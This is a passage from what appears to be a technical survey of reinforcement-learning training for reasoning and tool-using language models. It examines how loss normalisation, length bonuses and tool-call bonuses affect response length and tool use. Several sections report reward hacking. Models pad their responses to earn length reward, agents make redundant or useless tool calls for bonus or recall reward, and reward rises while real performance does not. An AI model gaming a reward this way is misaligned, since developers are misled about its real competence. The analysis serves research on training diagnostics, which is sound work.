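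With ε = 0.001, the error bound allows an error of 0.02, twice the size of the effect at 1,000 tokens, but ups and downs in the value estimate largely cancel along a response. For a long response, the sum of advantages is about (r − V(s₀))/(1 − λ), where V(s₀) is the value estimate at the start. The effect therefore depends on the response doing worse than the value model first predicted. It would fade if the policy always failed and the value model had learned to predict exactly that. Fatemi and colleagues expect the value model to stop short of this, because a penalty keeps it close to its earlier predictions, which start near zero.

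The optimiser also cannot lower the loss by exchanging a short response for a long one, because it only changes the probabilities of tokens in responses that the policy has already produced. The argument therefore depends entirely on the weight per token, which shrinks as T grows. Without the averaging, which is the same division by length that Liu and colleagues found in PPO code, T drops out of the formula.

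To test whether minimising the loss makes responses longer, Fatemi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with PPO on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so the reward was always −0.5. Responses grew longer as the loss fell, which they call direct evidence that minimising the loss drives the growth. The run shows that length can grow when the policy never succeeds. The correlation with the loss is weaker evidence, because the loss formula has the response length T in its denominator, so the loss would fall whatever made the responses longer.

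Under GRPO, by contrast, the same model's outputs on problems of this kind shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. Every answer was wrong, so all the advantages were zero. Fatemi and colleagues attribute the shrinking to the one remaining term in the loss, a penalty for departing from the original model.

### How much growth the biases explain

The length bias can also make responses shorter. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias shortens responses when accuracy is high and lengthens them when accuracy is low, and that these effects roughly balance in GRPO. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026), which describes a vision model for crowded scenes, reports that short outputs were more likely to have positive advantages early in training. It argues that dividing by length then pushed the model to report fewer objects. Fatemi and colleagues also trained on sets of competition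 problems that their model solved between 16% and 38% of the time on average. Accuracy rose and responses became shorter under both PPO and GRPO.

*Cliff* (2026) makes a rough estimate of the net pressure on length in a group of responses by adding the weights of all tokens that continue a response and subtracting the weights of those that end one. If every token has the same weight apart from its advantage, the estimate is positive when correct answers are longer on average than wrong ones, and negative when they are shorter. Training would then amplify whatever link between length and correctness already exists. This corrects a theorem by Fatemi and colleagues, who show that a negative advantage makes GRPO lower the probability of stopping. They hold the response's other tokens fixed, but a negative advantage also lowers the probability of those tokens, which makes stopping earlier more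 likely.

*Cliff* leaves out GRPO's division by length, but the same count can include it. For the four answers above, token averaging gives −0.54, a clear pressure towards shorter responses, while per-response averaging, which divides by each response's length, gives about −0.002. On this measure, the division by length removes nearly all of the pressure to shorten that long wrong answers would otherwise create. This leaves length free to drift but does not push responses to grow. The measure is crude, since it treats stopping as a real option at every token and assumes that no response hits the length limit.

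A large gap in length between wrong and correct answers doesn't prove the bias either, because hard questions produce both longer answers and more errors. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found such a gap after training Qwen3-1.7B-Base with per-response averaging, as Liu and colleagues would predict. But Fatemi and colleagues also found a gap in Phi-4, which they list among models not trained for long reasoning. Its correct answers averaged 529 tokens and its wrong ones 1,107.

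Responses to a question may grow longer because of updates from other questions. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) followed questions that the model already answered correctly every time. The responses all had zero advantage, yet they grew longer. The paper argues that learning on hard questions makes the model more likely to write words that start further reasoning, and that this habit spreads to easy questions. The finding is consistent with either a bias or useful learning on the hard questions.

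In the training runs that Liu and colleagues compared, response length at first rose along with reward under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO, so the bias cannot account for all the growth. How much of R1-Zero's growth the bias explains is unknown, and finding out would require repeating that run with a constant divisor.

*Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates* (Schwab, 2026) shows that dividing by length can make the expected update reduce an agent's success rate, which is worse than distorting length. The analysis covers algorithms that compare single attempts at different tasks, without GRPO's groups. In its main example, an agent succeeds after 100 steps 80% of the time, succeeds in one step 10% of the time and fails after 100 steps 10% of the time. Dividing by length favours the one-step success so heavily that the slow success becomes less likely, and part of its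 lost probability goes to failure. This happens only if the short success is at least about 33 times shorter than the other outcomes.

The reversal occurs only if lengths vary among the successes or among the failures, in addition to differing on average between the two groups. Search agents plausibly meet that condition, since they can answer one question from memory and another after ten searches. The harm may be temporary. In a simulation by Schwab, training with the division lost reward at first but later reached a higher reward than training without it.

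Tool output creates a further problem if the divisor counts it. Suppose the earlier search agent fails after writing 300 tokens of its own and receiving 2,000 tokens of search results. Each of its own tokens has a weight of −1/300 if the software divides by the number of those tokens, but only −1/2,300 if it divides by the full length. In the second case, failures with many searches receive a much smaller penalty per token than failures with none, so the number of searches could drift upwards for the same reason as response length in mathematics. Developers can rule this out by checking that the divisor excludes the tokens that the loss ignores.

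## Controlled experiments on response length

If GRPO's two divisions lengthen responses, an otherwise identical run without them should produce shorter ones. Liu and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, on competition mathematics, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO, which drops both divisions. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so it did not depend on length.

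In both runs, reward and response length initially rose together, as they had for R1-Zero. When the gains in reward slowed, responses kept getting longer under GRPO, while Dr. GRPO limited their growth. On five mathematics tests, the Dr. GRPO model's wrong answers were also substantially shorter than those of the GRPO model.

Liu and colleagues saw a similar difference in a Llama-3.2-3B model that had received extra pretraining on mathematics. With GRPO, the model's accuracy and response length both rose, which the researchers warn could falsely suggest that long reasoning had emerged in Llama. Dr. GRPO reduced the growth in length.

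Only the loss differed within each pair, so it probably caused the late growth in length, but not the early growth that both algorithms shared. During a training run, length that keeps rising after reward has levelled off is poor evidence of learning.

Dr. GRPO removes the division by length and the division by the standard deviation together, so the experiment cannot show which one mattered. Dividing by the standard deviation may have contributed by giving extra weight to hard questions. Separating the two effects would take two more runs, each with only one division removed.

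It is also unclear which algorithm, if either, has no effect of its own on length. GRPO may have pushed length up. Alternatively, because a constant divisor can itself create pressure to shorten responses, GRPO may have let length drift in a way that Dr. GRPO would have suppressed. The second possibility fits less well with the claim by Liu and colleagues that GRPO "artificially increases" length.

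### Rewards that pay for length

If longer reasoning leads to better answers, paying a model to reason at greater length might be expected to help. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, tried this on models that choose and call tools. They trained instruction-tuned models with GRPO on 4,000 examples. The normal reward ran from −3 to 4 and depended on the format of the output and on how closely the tool calls matched reference calls. In the experiment they added a bonus for the text that the model wrote as its thinking:

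bonus = min(thinking length / 512, 1)

The bonus therefore reached its maximum of 1 at 512 tokens. The untrained model rarely wrote more than half that length. In another version, the target rose steadily during training and had doubled by the end.

Thinking did get longer, especially in the Qwen models, but accuracy on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a test of tool use, mostly fell.

| Model | No bonus | Target of 512 | Rising target |
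|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 46.20% | 33.23% | 28.51% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 52.98% | 48.89% | 48.24% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 44.10% | 44.98% | 43.15% |

*Overall accuracy, from Qian and colleagues.*

The smallest model's performance dropped most on questions for which no available tool was suitable. It recognised this 56.44% of the time without the bonus, but only 4.52% of the time with the fixed bonus. Qian and colleagues suggest that excessive length leads to overthinking.

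The bonus may also have done harm by crowding out the rest of the reward. Qian and colleagues sampled four responses per question. If all four make the same correct call, after 200, 210, 220 and 230 tokens of thinking, every advantage is zero without the bonus. With it, the advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so even small differences in reward produce large advantages. By comparison, a correct answer in a group that is half right and half wrong gets an advantage of +1. As the model masters more questions, more of its training goes toward making responses longer. The experiment cannot separate this effect from any harm done by the longer thinking itself.

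The Llama result is weaker evidence either way, because the fixed bonus lengthened Llama's thinking less than it lengthened Qwen's. With the rising target, Llama's thinking grew more steadily, but its final accuracy was within a point of the run without a bonus, so the extra thinking seems to have helped this model little.

Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, tested five ways of encouraging length in a fine-tuned model that solved mathematics problems. The most direct was to set the reward to

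reward = response length / maximum length + correctness

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Any right answer still scores higher than any wrong one. But a very short wrong answer scores close to −1, and one that fills the available space scores 0. On a problem that the model cannot solve, it can therefore raise its score only by writing more.

This reward lengthened responses more than the other four methods did, and performance fell. Chen and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means obtaining reward in a way the designers did not intend. When they read samples, they found that as responses grew longer, fewer finished within the length limit. Some of the lost accuracy therefore came from the limit, and a higher limit might have reduced the loss.

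In another of the five methods, Chen and colleagues gave no reward for length but trained only on questions for which the model's correct answers were longer, on average, than its wrong ones. Responses still grew longer, which fits the argument in *Cliff* that training amplifies any link between length and correctness in the sampled answers. Performance again suffered, even though longer answers to the selected questions had tended to be better.

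Four of the five methods clearly reduced performance. The exception rewarded words associated with checking and reconsidering, such as "wait" and "verify", up to 20 per response. Responses also grew longer under this reward, so greater length does not always hurt performance.

Chen and colleagues' experiments suggest that pushing response length up directly does not improve the model. This is a narrower finding than their conclusion that length is "a consequence, not a cause" of better performance. A length bonus rewards padding as readily as useful working, so its failure is weak evidence about whether the extra working that a model adds when only correct answers earn reward improves performance.

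A reward can also encourage longer responses without measuring length. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about recordings. They rewarded correct answers and also reasoning that met a list of criteria, as judged by a second model. Longer reasoning can satisfy more criteria, so they added a penalty proportional to length.

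The balance between these terms determined how much the model wrote. Its reasoning tended to be too long when the penalty was small and became too compressed when the penalty was large. Yu and colleagues report that with the combination they chose, the length stabilized without "degenerate collapse and unbounded growth". A length curve from such a run mostly reflects the weights the developers chose.

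The effect on accuracy is much less clear. On MMAR, a test with 1,000 questions about speech, sound and music, accuracy was 64.6% without the penalty. With penalty weights of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, it was 63.7%, 66.1%, 65.8% and 64.4%. Yu and colleagues see a best setting in the middle of the range. But each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points from the choice of questions alone, so the differences on this test could be noise.

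### Length and accuracy moving separately

Response length and accuracy can diverge even when the reward includes no bonus or penalty for length. In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained 7-billion-parameter models on puzzles about islanders who either always tell the truth or always lie. In their main run, the two rose together. Average response length grew from 500 to 2,000 tokens over the first 1,000 steps, and average accuracy on the puzzles rose from 19% to 89% by the end of training.

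Xie and colleagues then compared two runs that used the same algorithm and the same starting model. In one, reward and validation accuracy improved significantly while responses became slightly shorter. In the other, responses grew steadily longer with no improvement in either measure. They conclude that changes in length are probably a by-product of training, not a cause of better reasoning.

The two runs also differed in training settings and puzzle difficulty, so this is not a controlled test of the effect of length. The settings may have kept the second model from learning, regardless of how much it wrote. Still, the comparison shows that longer responses are neither proof of improvement nor necessary for it.

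Chen and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, in which only the starting point for reinforcement learning differed. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on about 5,000 solutions constructed to include reflection and checking, and another on about 50,000 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the first copy then averaged 1,151 tokens per response and the second 5,078.

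Both copies improved during reinforcement learning, but the first copy's responses grew steadily longer, while the second's fluctuated or became shorter. A plausible explanation is that a model with brief initial answers improves by adding useful steps, whereas one with very long answers can drop steps that don't help. Whether responses should lengthen in a successful run therefore depends on how long they are at the start.

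Fine-tuning on the constructed solutions nearly doubled the model's average response length on those 500 problems, from 630 to 1,151 tokens, but its accuracy fell from 47.04% to 19.72%.

Smaller changes in training also affected response length and accuracy differently. Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter base model with a short prompt and with a long one that described how to reason. Test accuracy was similar, but the model with the long prompt wrote shorter responses. When Xie and colleagues trained a base model and an instruction-tuned model in the same way, the base model's responses grew faster, but the instruction-tuned model stayed slightly more accurate.

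### Growth on questions already solved

*Anti-Length Shift* found that responses grew longer on questions with zero advantage, which the model could already solve when training began. This happened on both training and test questions, so the model was not just memorising longer answers to particular problems.

The same paper measured how often the model wrote words such as "however" and "wait". Their use increased on both easy and hard questions, but more on the hard ones. The paper presents this as support for its explanation that a habit learned on hard questions spreads to easy ones.

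A model that writes longer responses will usually use more of these words too, so a rise in both word counts and response length does not establish this explanation. The loss in these runs was also divided by response length, so the bias described by Liu and colleagues could have contributed to the growth in length.

Supervised fine-tuning also lengthened the answers to easy questions. It uses no advantages and does not learn from wrong answers, so GRPO's treatment of long wrong answers cannot explain that increase. But fine-tuning on long solutions would directly teach a model to write long answers, so the two kinds of training may lengthen answers for different reasons.

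Under either explanation, some of the increase in average length comes from questions on which the model had nothing left to learn. A developer can check for this by plotting length separately for questions that the starting model always solved.

### Cutting length without losing accuracy

*Anti-Length Shift* uses a method called Dynamic Outlier Truncation to stop this growth. The method applies only when every response to a question is correct. If one of those responses is more than three standard deviations longer than the group's average, the software cuts it off at that threshold and grades it again. The shortened response has usually lost its final answer, so it counts as wrong.

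This affects only about 0.5% of responses, but GRPO gives each one a large weight. The experiments used 32 responses per question. If one fails because it was truncated and the other 31 are correct, the failure has an advantage of about −5.6 and each success about +0.2. Training then strongly discourages the very long answer, whereas if all 32 had been correct, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the group.

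The paper applied the method to three sizes of a model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's solutions. One set of runs limited responses to about 4,000 tokens during training and another to about 8,000. In testing, all the models could write up to 32,768 tokens.

| Model size | Before training | Trained with 4,000-token limit | Trained with 8,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 30.0%, 15,498 tokens | 43.1%, 3,342 tokens | 52.2%, 5,151 tokens |
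| 7 billion | 55.1%, 13,088 tokens | 54.8%, 2,958 tokens | 62.6%, 4,903 tokens |
| 32 billion | 72.4%, 10,299 tokens | 65.3%, 2,622 tokens | 73.2%, 4,151 tokens |

*Accuracy and mean response length on AIME 2024, from Anti-Length Shift.*

With the higher limit, all three models wrote less than half as much as before and were at least as accurate. Much of their original text was therefore unnecessary for this level of performance. But the models had also received more training in mathematics, so the gains in accuracy do not show that shorter reasoning is better.

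A fairer comparison is with a 7-billion-parameter model evidently trained on the same questions with the DAPO algorithm but without truncation. It scored 57.6% and used 9,983 tokens on average, while the model trained with truncation scored 62.6% and used 4,903. This shows that a model can do at least as well with much shorter responses. It does not isolate the effect of truncation, because the training recipes also differed in other ways, including the measures *Anti-Length Shift* took to keep training stable.

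Training a model to give shorter responses can also change how it reasons. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) gives extra reward to correct answers that stay within a target length. This training reduced the rate of backtracking, in which a model abandons one approach and tries another, from over 30% to just above 10%, while other reasoning behaviours held steady. When *Anti-Length Shift* tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way, the model scored 32.6% on AIME 2024 with an average of 8,349 tokens, compared with 30.0% and 15,498 tokens for the model it started from. Much of the backtracking in such a model therefore seems unnecessary, although people often take it as a sign of careful thought.

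### When longer reasoning helps

The truncation experiments also provide the best evidence here that longer responses help. At every model size, the runs with the 8,000-token limit produced longer responses than those with the 4,000-token limit and scored between 7.8 and 9.1 points higher. Under the lower limit, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 7.1 points worse than it had before training. Having more tokens for reasoning clearly helped on these problems, even though the original models used far more than they needed.

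*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) similarly found that longer responses helped only up to a point, with accuracy highest at an intermediate length. However, the most common answer across repeated attempts at each problem kept getting more accurate as responses grew longer.

These two findings are compatible because accuracy counts every attempt, while the most common answer is right whenever the correct answer appears more often than any other. In an invented example with ten problems, a model giving medium-length responses answers six problems correctly in 95% of attempts. On the other four, it is right in 5% of attempts and usually gives the same wrong answer. Its accuracy is (6 × 0.95 + 4 × 0.05)/10 = 59%, and its most common answer is right on six problems.

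With longer responses, the model answers eight problems correctly in 65% of attempts and the other two in 5%. Its accuracy falls to (8 × 0.65 + 2 × 0.05)/10 = 53%, but its most common answer is now right on more problems, eight of the ten. Longer responses could have both effects if they give the model more chances to find a good approach and more chances to make a mistake afterwards.

Mean training reward measures the accuracy of single attempts, so in this example it would fall as responses got longer. A developer who planned to sample many answers and take the most common one would wrongly conclude from this fall that longer reasoning was useless. For an agent that gets only one attempt, such as one that changes a customer's booking, the fall in reward would be the more relevant result.

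### What has been checked on multi-turn agents

None of the training experiments in this section had a model act over several live turns. Most used mathematics problems, and the others used logic puzzles, questions about recordings and single steps of tool use.

The work by Qian and colleagues comes closest to agentic training. They split recorded multi-step dialogues into separate examples, with the earlier steps in the prompt. The model earned reward only for the next step, so its own earlier calls never affected the later ones. Their test included multi-turn tasks, but the three models scored between 0% and 4.5% on them with or without a length bonus, which is too low to reveal any effect.

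The results could well differ for agents. In many agent systems, the reasoning from one turn stays in the context for the next, leaving less room for later tool results. Padding could therefore do more harm to an agent than to a model that answers a single question. But a little more reasoning before an irreversible action might help far more than the same amount of text in a mathematics solution.

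Anyone who repeats these experiments on agents will also have to decide which tokens count towards length. In the earlier search-agent example, each search returned 500 tokens of text. If a length bonus with a target of 512 tokens counted that text, the agent could earn nearly all of the bonus with one unnecessary search.

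## Controlled experiments on tool-call counts

Changing the reward can multiply an agent's tool calls without making it better at its task. In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer chemistry questions with tools that look up compounds and calculate their properties. Each question had a reference chain of tool calls, averaging 3.15 calls. They trained copies of the model for 100 steps under different rewards, without first fine-tuning it on examples.

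One reward measured only recall, the share of the reference calls that the agent made with the right arguments, and did not penalize extra calls. The resulting agent made 18.33 calls per question, half of them to a tool it had already used, and in 97% of episodes it used up its budget without answering. The budget was 16, so some turns presumably contained several calls. Training raised the share of reference tools that the agent called from 86% to 98%, but lowered the share of its calls that were correct choices from 85% to 20%.

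The other rewards used F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of the agent's calls that belong to the reference chain. If an agent makes all three reference calls and 15 others, its recall is 1, but its F1 is 2 × 3/(3 + 18) = 0.29. Dariani and colleagues scaled rewards from −1 to 1, so this agent would get 1 under recall and −0.43 under F1. Agents trained with F1 made between 3.06 and 3.16 calls per question and always finished.

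An agent could make the right number of calls and still answer incorrectly. The agent that averaged 3.06 calls answered 60% of the questions correctly, up from 54% before training.

The number of tool calls can fall while accuracy improves substantially. An untrained 8-billion-parameter Llama model had 85% recall and 37% precision, which implies roughly seven calls per question. Reinforcement learning with an F1 reward reduced this to about three, and the share of correct answers rose from 24.5% to 62.5%.

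### Bonuses for calling tools

Most agentic tasks have no reference chain, so developers who want more tool use sometimes reward the calls themselves. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (Qin, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of this reward on a 32-billion-parameter model trained to solve mathematics problems with a code interpreter.

Without a bonus, the number of calls soon dropped. The model's early programs often failed because of missing imports or undefined variables, and it went back to reasoning in text. With a constant bonus of 0.1 for each turn containing a valid call, capped at 1 in total, the number of calls kept increasing. Eventually the model ran out of context before submitting an answer, and accuracy fell. A bonus that shrank to zero during training avoided both problems.

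Qin and colleagues capped the bonus to keep it smaller than the outcome reward, which was 1 for success and −1 for failure. The cap still allowed a bad trade. If p is the success rate and n the number of calls, up to 10, the expected reward is

2p − 1 + 0.1n

leaving out a small term for correct formatting. Going from two calls to ten adds 0.8, so it pays even if the success rate falls by almost 40 percentage points. When the bonus has shrunk to half its weight, it pays only if the fall is smaller than 20 points.

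Qin and colleagues tested the shrinking bonus alongside a method that trains the model again on its own past successes. The bonus raised accuracy in all eight comparisons on competition mathematics and in six of eight on simulated housework and shopping. One of the two drops in accuracy is doubtful because the scores without the bonus are identical in all seven columns to those of a smaller model trained with another algorithm.

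As long as each tool call earns a bonus, a rising count mainly confirms that the bonus works. A count that stays high after the bonus has reached zero is better evidence that the calls help, although behavior learned under the bonus could also persist for a while.

Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, trained tool use and answer accuracy in separate stages. Their agent answers questions about images and can zoom, rotate, flip or draw. It earned reward in the first stage for using the tools correctly, such as zooming in on the right object, and in the second for correct answers. Both stages also rewarded correct formatting.

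The model trained in stages scored 77.3% on a test with rotated and flipped documents. A model trained with both kinds of reward at once scored 58.1%, and Dong and colleagues report that such models often reverted to reasoning in text. Each stage lasted 200 steps, so the staged model may also have had twice as much training.

Another experiment added a simpler bonus for tool use to the accuracy reward. The agent often skipped the tools without this bonus. The bonus increased the number of calls, but the agent often wrote its answer before making them, so those calls could not have contributed to the answer. Scores on the rotated documents still rose from 62.6% to 71.1%, while those on one set of high-resolution images fell from 89.5% to 80.3%.

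A reward can also steer the tool-call count towards a particular number. *S1-VL* (2026) describes a scientific model from ScienceOne AI that examines images by writing Python code. Its final reward includes a bonus of 0.1 for using any tool, added to stop the model from avoiding tools entirely, and up to 0.1 for efficiency. Together, these bonuses total 0 for no calls, 0.2 for one call, 0.195 for two, 0.16 for four and 0.1 for eight. If the mean in such a run settled near one call, the reward could explain it, whether or not one look at the image was usually enough.

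### Failed calls and retries

Call counts can also grow without any bonus, because failed calls lead to more calls. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) followed a 3-billion-parameter model through 500 steps of training on mathematics with Python. Only the final answer earned reward. Accuracy on validation problems peaked at 39.0% at step 200, then fell to 26.6%, below the 35% of a comparison model without tools.

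| | Steps 1–200 | Steps 201–500 |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories with at least one call | 67.8% | 72.1% |
| Calls per correct trajectory | 1.13 | 1.16 |
| Calls per wrong trajectory | 1.13 | 2.03 |
| Calls that ran without error | 69.4% | 48.4% |

*Averages over training batches, from When Credit Turns Against Tools.*

A developer who plotted only the share of trajectories with a call would have seen a stable or slightly rising line. The mean number of calls would have looked even better, rising from 1.1 to roughly 0.25 × 1.16 + 0.75 × 2.03 = 1.8, given that about 25% of trajectories were correct in the later period. But the number of calls that ran without error rose only from about 0.8 to 0.9 per trajectory. Nearly all the growth came from failed calls and occurred in wrong trajectories.

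Retries account for much of this pattern. At step 500, the model made another call in its next turn 89.4% of the time if its first call had failed, and 11.9% of the time if it had succeeded. It also wrote more after a failure, a median of 2,048 tokens compared with 107 after a success. Most of the paper's other experiments limit a single turn to 2,048 tokens, so many of the continuations after failures may have been runaway text that the software cut off.

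Retries were more common in wrong trajectories for all four mathematics models the paper examined, and also in coding and simulated shopping. The gap ranged from 7 percentage points in shopping to 38 for a small Llama model. Hard problems probably lead to both broken code and wrong answers, so the gap does not mean that retrying causes failure. Retrying is often the right response to an error. In an example from Dariani and colleagues, the chemistry agent misspelled an argument's name, received an error message and repeated the call correctly.

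### When updates count against tool calls

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* argues that these long failures distort training. A wrong trajectory's negative advantage also penalises its successful tool calls. If wrong trajectories contain enough tool-call tokens, the negative advantages on tool-call tokens outweigh the positive ones.

The paper studies a variant of GRPO that counts a trajectory's reward once for each of its turns when computing the group's mean and standard deviation. It also uses token averaging. For rewards of 1 or 0, the total credit for tool calls in a group with both correct and wrong answers is

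C = (1/N) Σᵢ mᵢAᵢ = (Mσ/N)(m̄₊ − m̄₋)

Here mᵢ is the number of tool-call tokens that the model wrote in trajectory i, and Aᵢ is the trajectory's advantage. The group has N generated tokens and M turns in total, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The terms m̄₊ and m̄₋ are the average number of tool-call tokens per turn in correct and wrong trajectories, respectively. The credit is therefore negative exactly when wrong trajectories have more tool-call tokens per turn than correct ones, even if most trajectories are correct.

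Suppose a correct trajectory has two turns and 60 tool-call tokens, and a wrong one has four turns and 200 tool-call tokens. Two of the six turns have a reward of 1, so the mean is 1/3 and the standard deviation is 0.471. The advantages are about +1.41 and −0.71. Before division by N, the credit is 60 × 1.41 − 200 × 0.71, or about −57. The formula gives the same result, 6 × 0.471 × (30 − 50).

The sign of the credit can depend on the training software. According to the paper, the released code for Search-R1 and *TORL* counts each trajectory's reward once, regardless of the number of turns. The advantages in the example are then +1 and −1, and the sign depends on the number of tool-call tokens per trajectory instead of per turn. If the wrong trajectory had 100 tool-call tokens, the credit would be about +14 when rewards are counted once per turn and −40 when they are counted once per trajectory.

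Loss aggregation also affects the credit. The paper recalculated the credit for the same 500 batches and found that it was negative in 80.8% of them under token averaging and in 8.2% when each trajectory had equal weight. Token averaging gives long wrong trajectories more influence, as it did in the earlier comparison of aggregation rules. Because the recalculation used existing batches, it does not establish that training with equal weights would have prevented the decline.

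The model also kept calling tools despite the negative credit. The share of trajectories with a call rose slightly, and the calls became less reliable. One reason may be that the sum counts all tool-call tokens alike. An update that makes a faulty line of code less likely does not necessarily make the model less likely to start a program.

The sign of the credit is also a poor warning signal, because wrong trajectories already had more tool-call tokens per turn than correct ones in 173 of the first 200 batches, while validation accuracy was still improving. The size of the gap is more informative. It averaged 24 tokens per turn in those batches and 122 in the later ones, although this growth could be a result of the decline as well as a cause.

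The paper's best evidence for the mechanism comes from changing the credit given to tool-call tokens. When the average advantage of these tokens in a group is negative, one part of its proposed method, TACA, raises the average to zero by adding the same amount to each token's advantage. In the example, the average over the 260 tool-call tokens is −0.22, so it adds 0.22 to each. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six mathematics tests was 33.2% with this step and 30.3% without it. The full method, which has two other parts, beat the standard algorithm by between 1.6 and 4.6 points on all four models tested. The paper used one random seed for training, so the smaller differences could be luck.

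### Reward that rises as tool use disappears

An agent can also earn more reward by no longer using its tools. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with TACA and with ReTool, an earlier method for teaching models to use a code interpreter. Training accuracy rose with both methods. It averaged 49.2% with ReTool and 48.1% with TACA over the first 100 steps, so TACA looked no better on the reward curves.

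The ReTool agent called the interpreter in only 1.5% of its trajectories, although the prompt required at least one program, while the TACA agent called it in 75.8%. On the six tests, the ReTool agent averaged 28.6%, almost the same as a model trained without tools (28.3%). The TACA agent averaged 33.2%.

Tool use may have disappeared because the untrained model did better without it. Its average accuracy was 21.0% when it answered in text and only 5.5% when the prompt asked it to use code, so answering directly was the quickest way to earn more reward. Qin and colleagues' runs without a bonus followed a similar course. Rising reward in such a run is evidence that the model answers the training problems better, but not that it has learned to use a tool.

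### Whether more calls help

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, report that fewer, more deliberate calls outperformed frequent calls. They conclude that performance depends on making accurate calls that fit into the reasoning. The advantage of fewer calls is more striking because their reward included a capped bonus of 0.1 per call. However, a more capable model may need fewer calls and also answer more accurately, so a link between low counts and high accuracy does not show that removing calls would help.

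Dong and colleagues provide more controlled evidence, because they changed one part of the training at a time and recorded both accuracy and calls.

| Change in training | Accuracy | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller penalty for zooming in on irrelevant areas | 42.9% to 46.3% | 2.13 to 3.20 |
| Only rotated or flipped images in the first stage | 67.1% to 79.4% | 6.98 to 4.26 |
| Partial credit for nearly correct drawing | 37.9% to 39.1% | 2.43 to 2.65 |

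*Each row uses a different test, from Dong and colleagues.*

Accuracy improved in all three cases, while calls increased in two and decreased in one. When the first stage included images that were already upright, the agent learned to pick the original image and ignore the rotated ones. Removing those images made it correct the orientation, and it needed fewer attempts. The smaller zoom penalty encouraged it to look at more of the image. A rise or fall in the count is not a reliable sign of progress unless we know what the calls were for.

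The value of extra calls may depend on the question. Qin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter search agent that averaged about 14 calls. It scored higher than Search-R1 on all four sets of questions that need several facts, averaging 38.1% compared with 32.1%. On three sets of questions that usually need only one fact, it averaged 44.3%, compared with 46.7% for Search-R1. This fits the idea that many searches help with complicated questions but distract the agent on simple ones. However, the two agents also differed in training method and search index, so the number of calls may not be the reason.

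### Allowing more turns

Tool-call counts can rise because the developer raised the turn limit, or because the agent changed its own behaviour and took more turns under a fixed limit. The two can look the same on a plot, since an agent that often reaches its limit will usually make more calls as soon as the limit rises. If accuracy rises at the same time, the old limit was probably limiting the agent's accuracy, as the length limit did for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

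Raising the limit on tool calls may also have no effect on the count. In some ZeroTIR runs, the agent averaged far fewer calls than the limit of 20. Raising that limit to 40 would probably change little, so the experiment would not test whether the agent could benefit from more calls.

Qin and colleagues varied a related limit, the total context available for reasoning, code and tool output. Raising it from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens improved accuracy in all twelve comparisons on competition mathematics, by 0.6 to 4.7 points. They attribute the gains to room for more turns and more reasoning, but the experiment cannot separate the two effects. They also raised the limit in both training and testing, so it is unclear at which stage the extra room helped.

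A cleaner test would run one trained agent on the same questions with limits of, say, one, two, four and eight tool calls. When the agent reaches the limit, the software should ask for a final answer, so that the agent doesn't fail only because it hasn't given one. If accuracy is the same with two calls as with eight, the later calls are not helping on those questions. If accuracy keeps rising with the limit, the later calls are helping, though further training might still teach the agent to manage with fewer.

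### Counts that are easier to interpret

The most useful addition to a plot of tool calls is the number of calls that ran successfully. In the declining run above, this number barely changed while total calls rose by about 60%. A success rate alone is less reliable because it depends on how the software handles steps without calls. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* records the rate as zero for such steps. The ReTool agent made calls in only 27 of its first 100 steps, so its plotted rate could not average more than 27%, although 79% of its calls ran without error. Dividing all successful calls by all attempted calls avoids this problem.

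Calls that run without error can still be redundant. The share of repeated calls would have revealed this in the chemistry agent trained for recall, where it reached 50%, compared with at most 4% under the F1 rewards. This share depends on what counts as a repeat. Dariani and colleagues counted any second use of the same tool, which would make every search after the first a repeat for a search agent. Counting only calls with identical arguments would suit a search agent better but would miss reworded queries.

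Counting tool calls separately for correct and wrong trajectories showed where the growth occurred in the declining run, but these counts still partly reflect how difficult the questions are. Comparing correct and wrong attempts at the same question, within one GRPO group, removes this effect, but it only works for questions with both outcomes.

Fixed difficulty labels can help show whether an agent has learned when to use a tool. Yu, Yang and colleagues sampled eight attempts at each training problem from their starting model. They labelled a problem easy if at least 75% of the attempts were correct and hard if at most 25% were, leaving out problems that the model always or never solved. They used the labels to select training data, but the same labels could be used to plot tool calls separately for easy and hard problems. If an agent is learning when to use a tool, its calls might rise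 on hard problems and stay level or fall on easy ones.

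## Reports of runs in which reward rose and performance did not

The reward still measured correct answers in the runs where tool use vanished. Many agentic runs reward several things, so the total can rise while accuracy falls.

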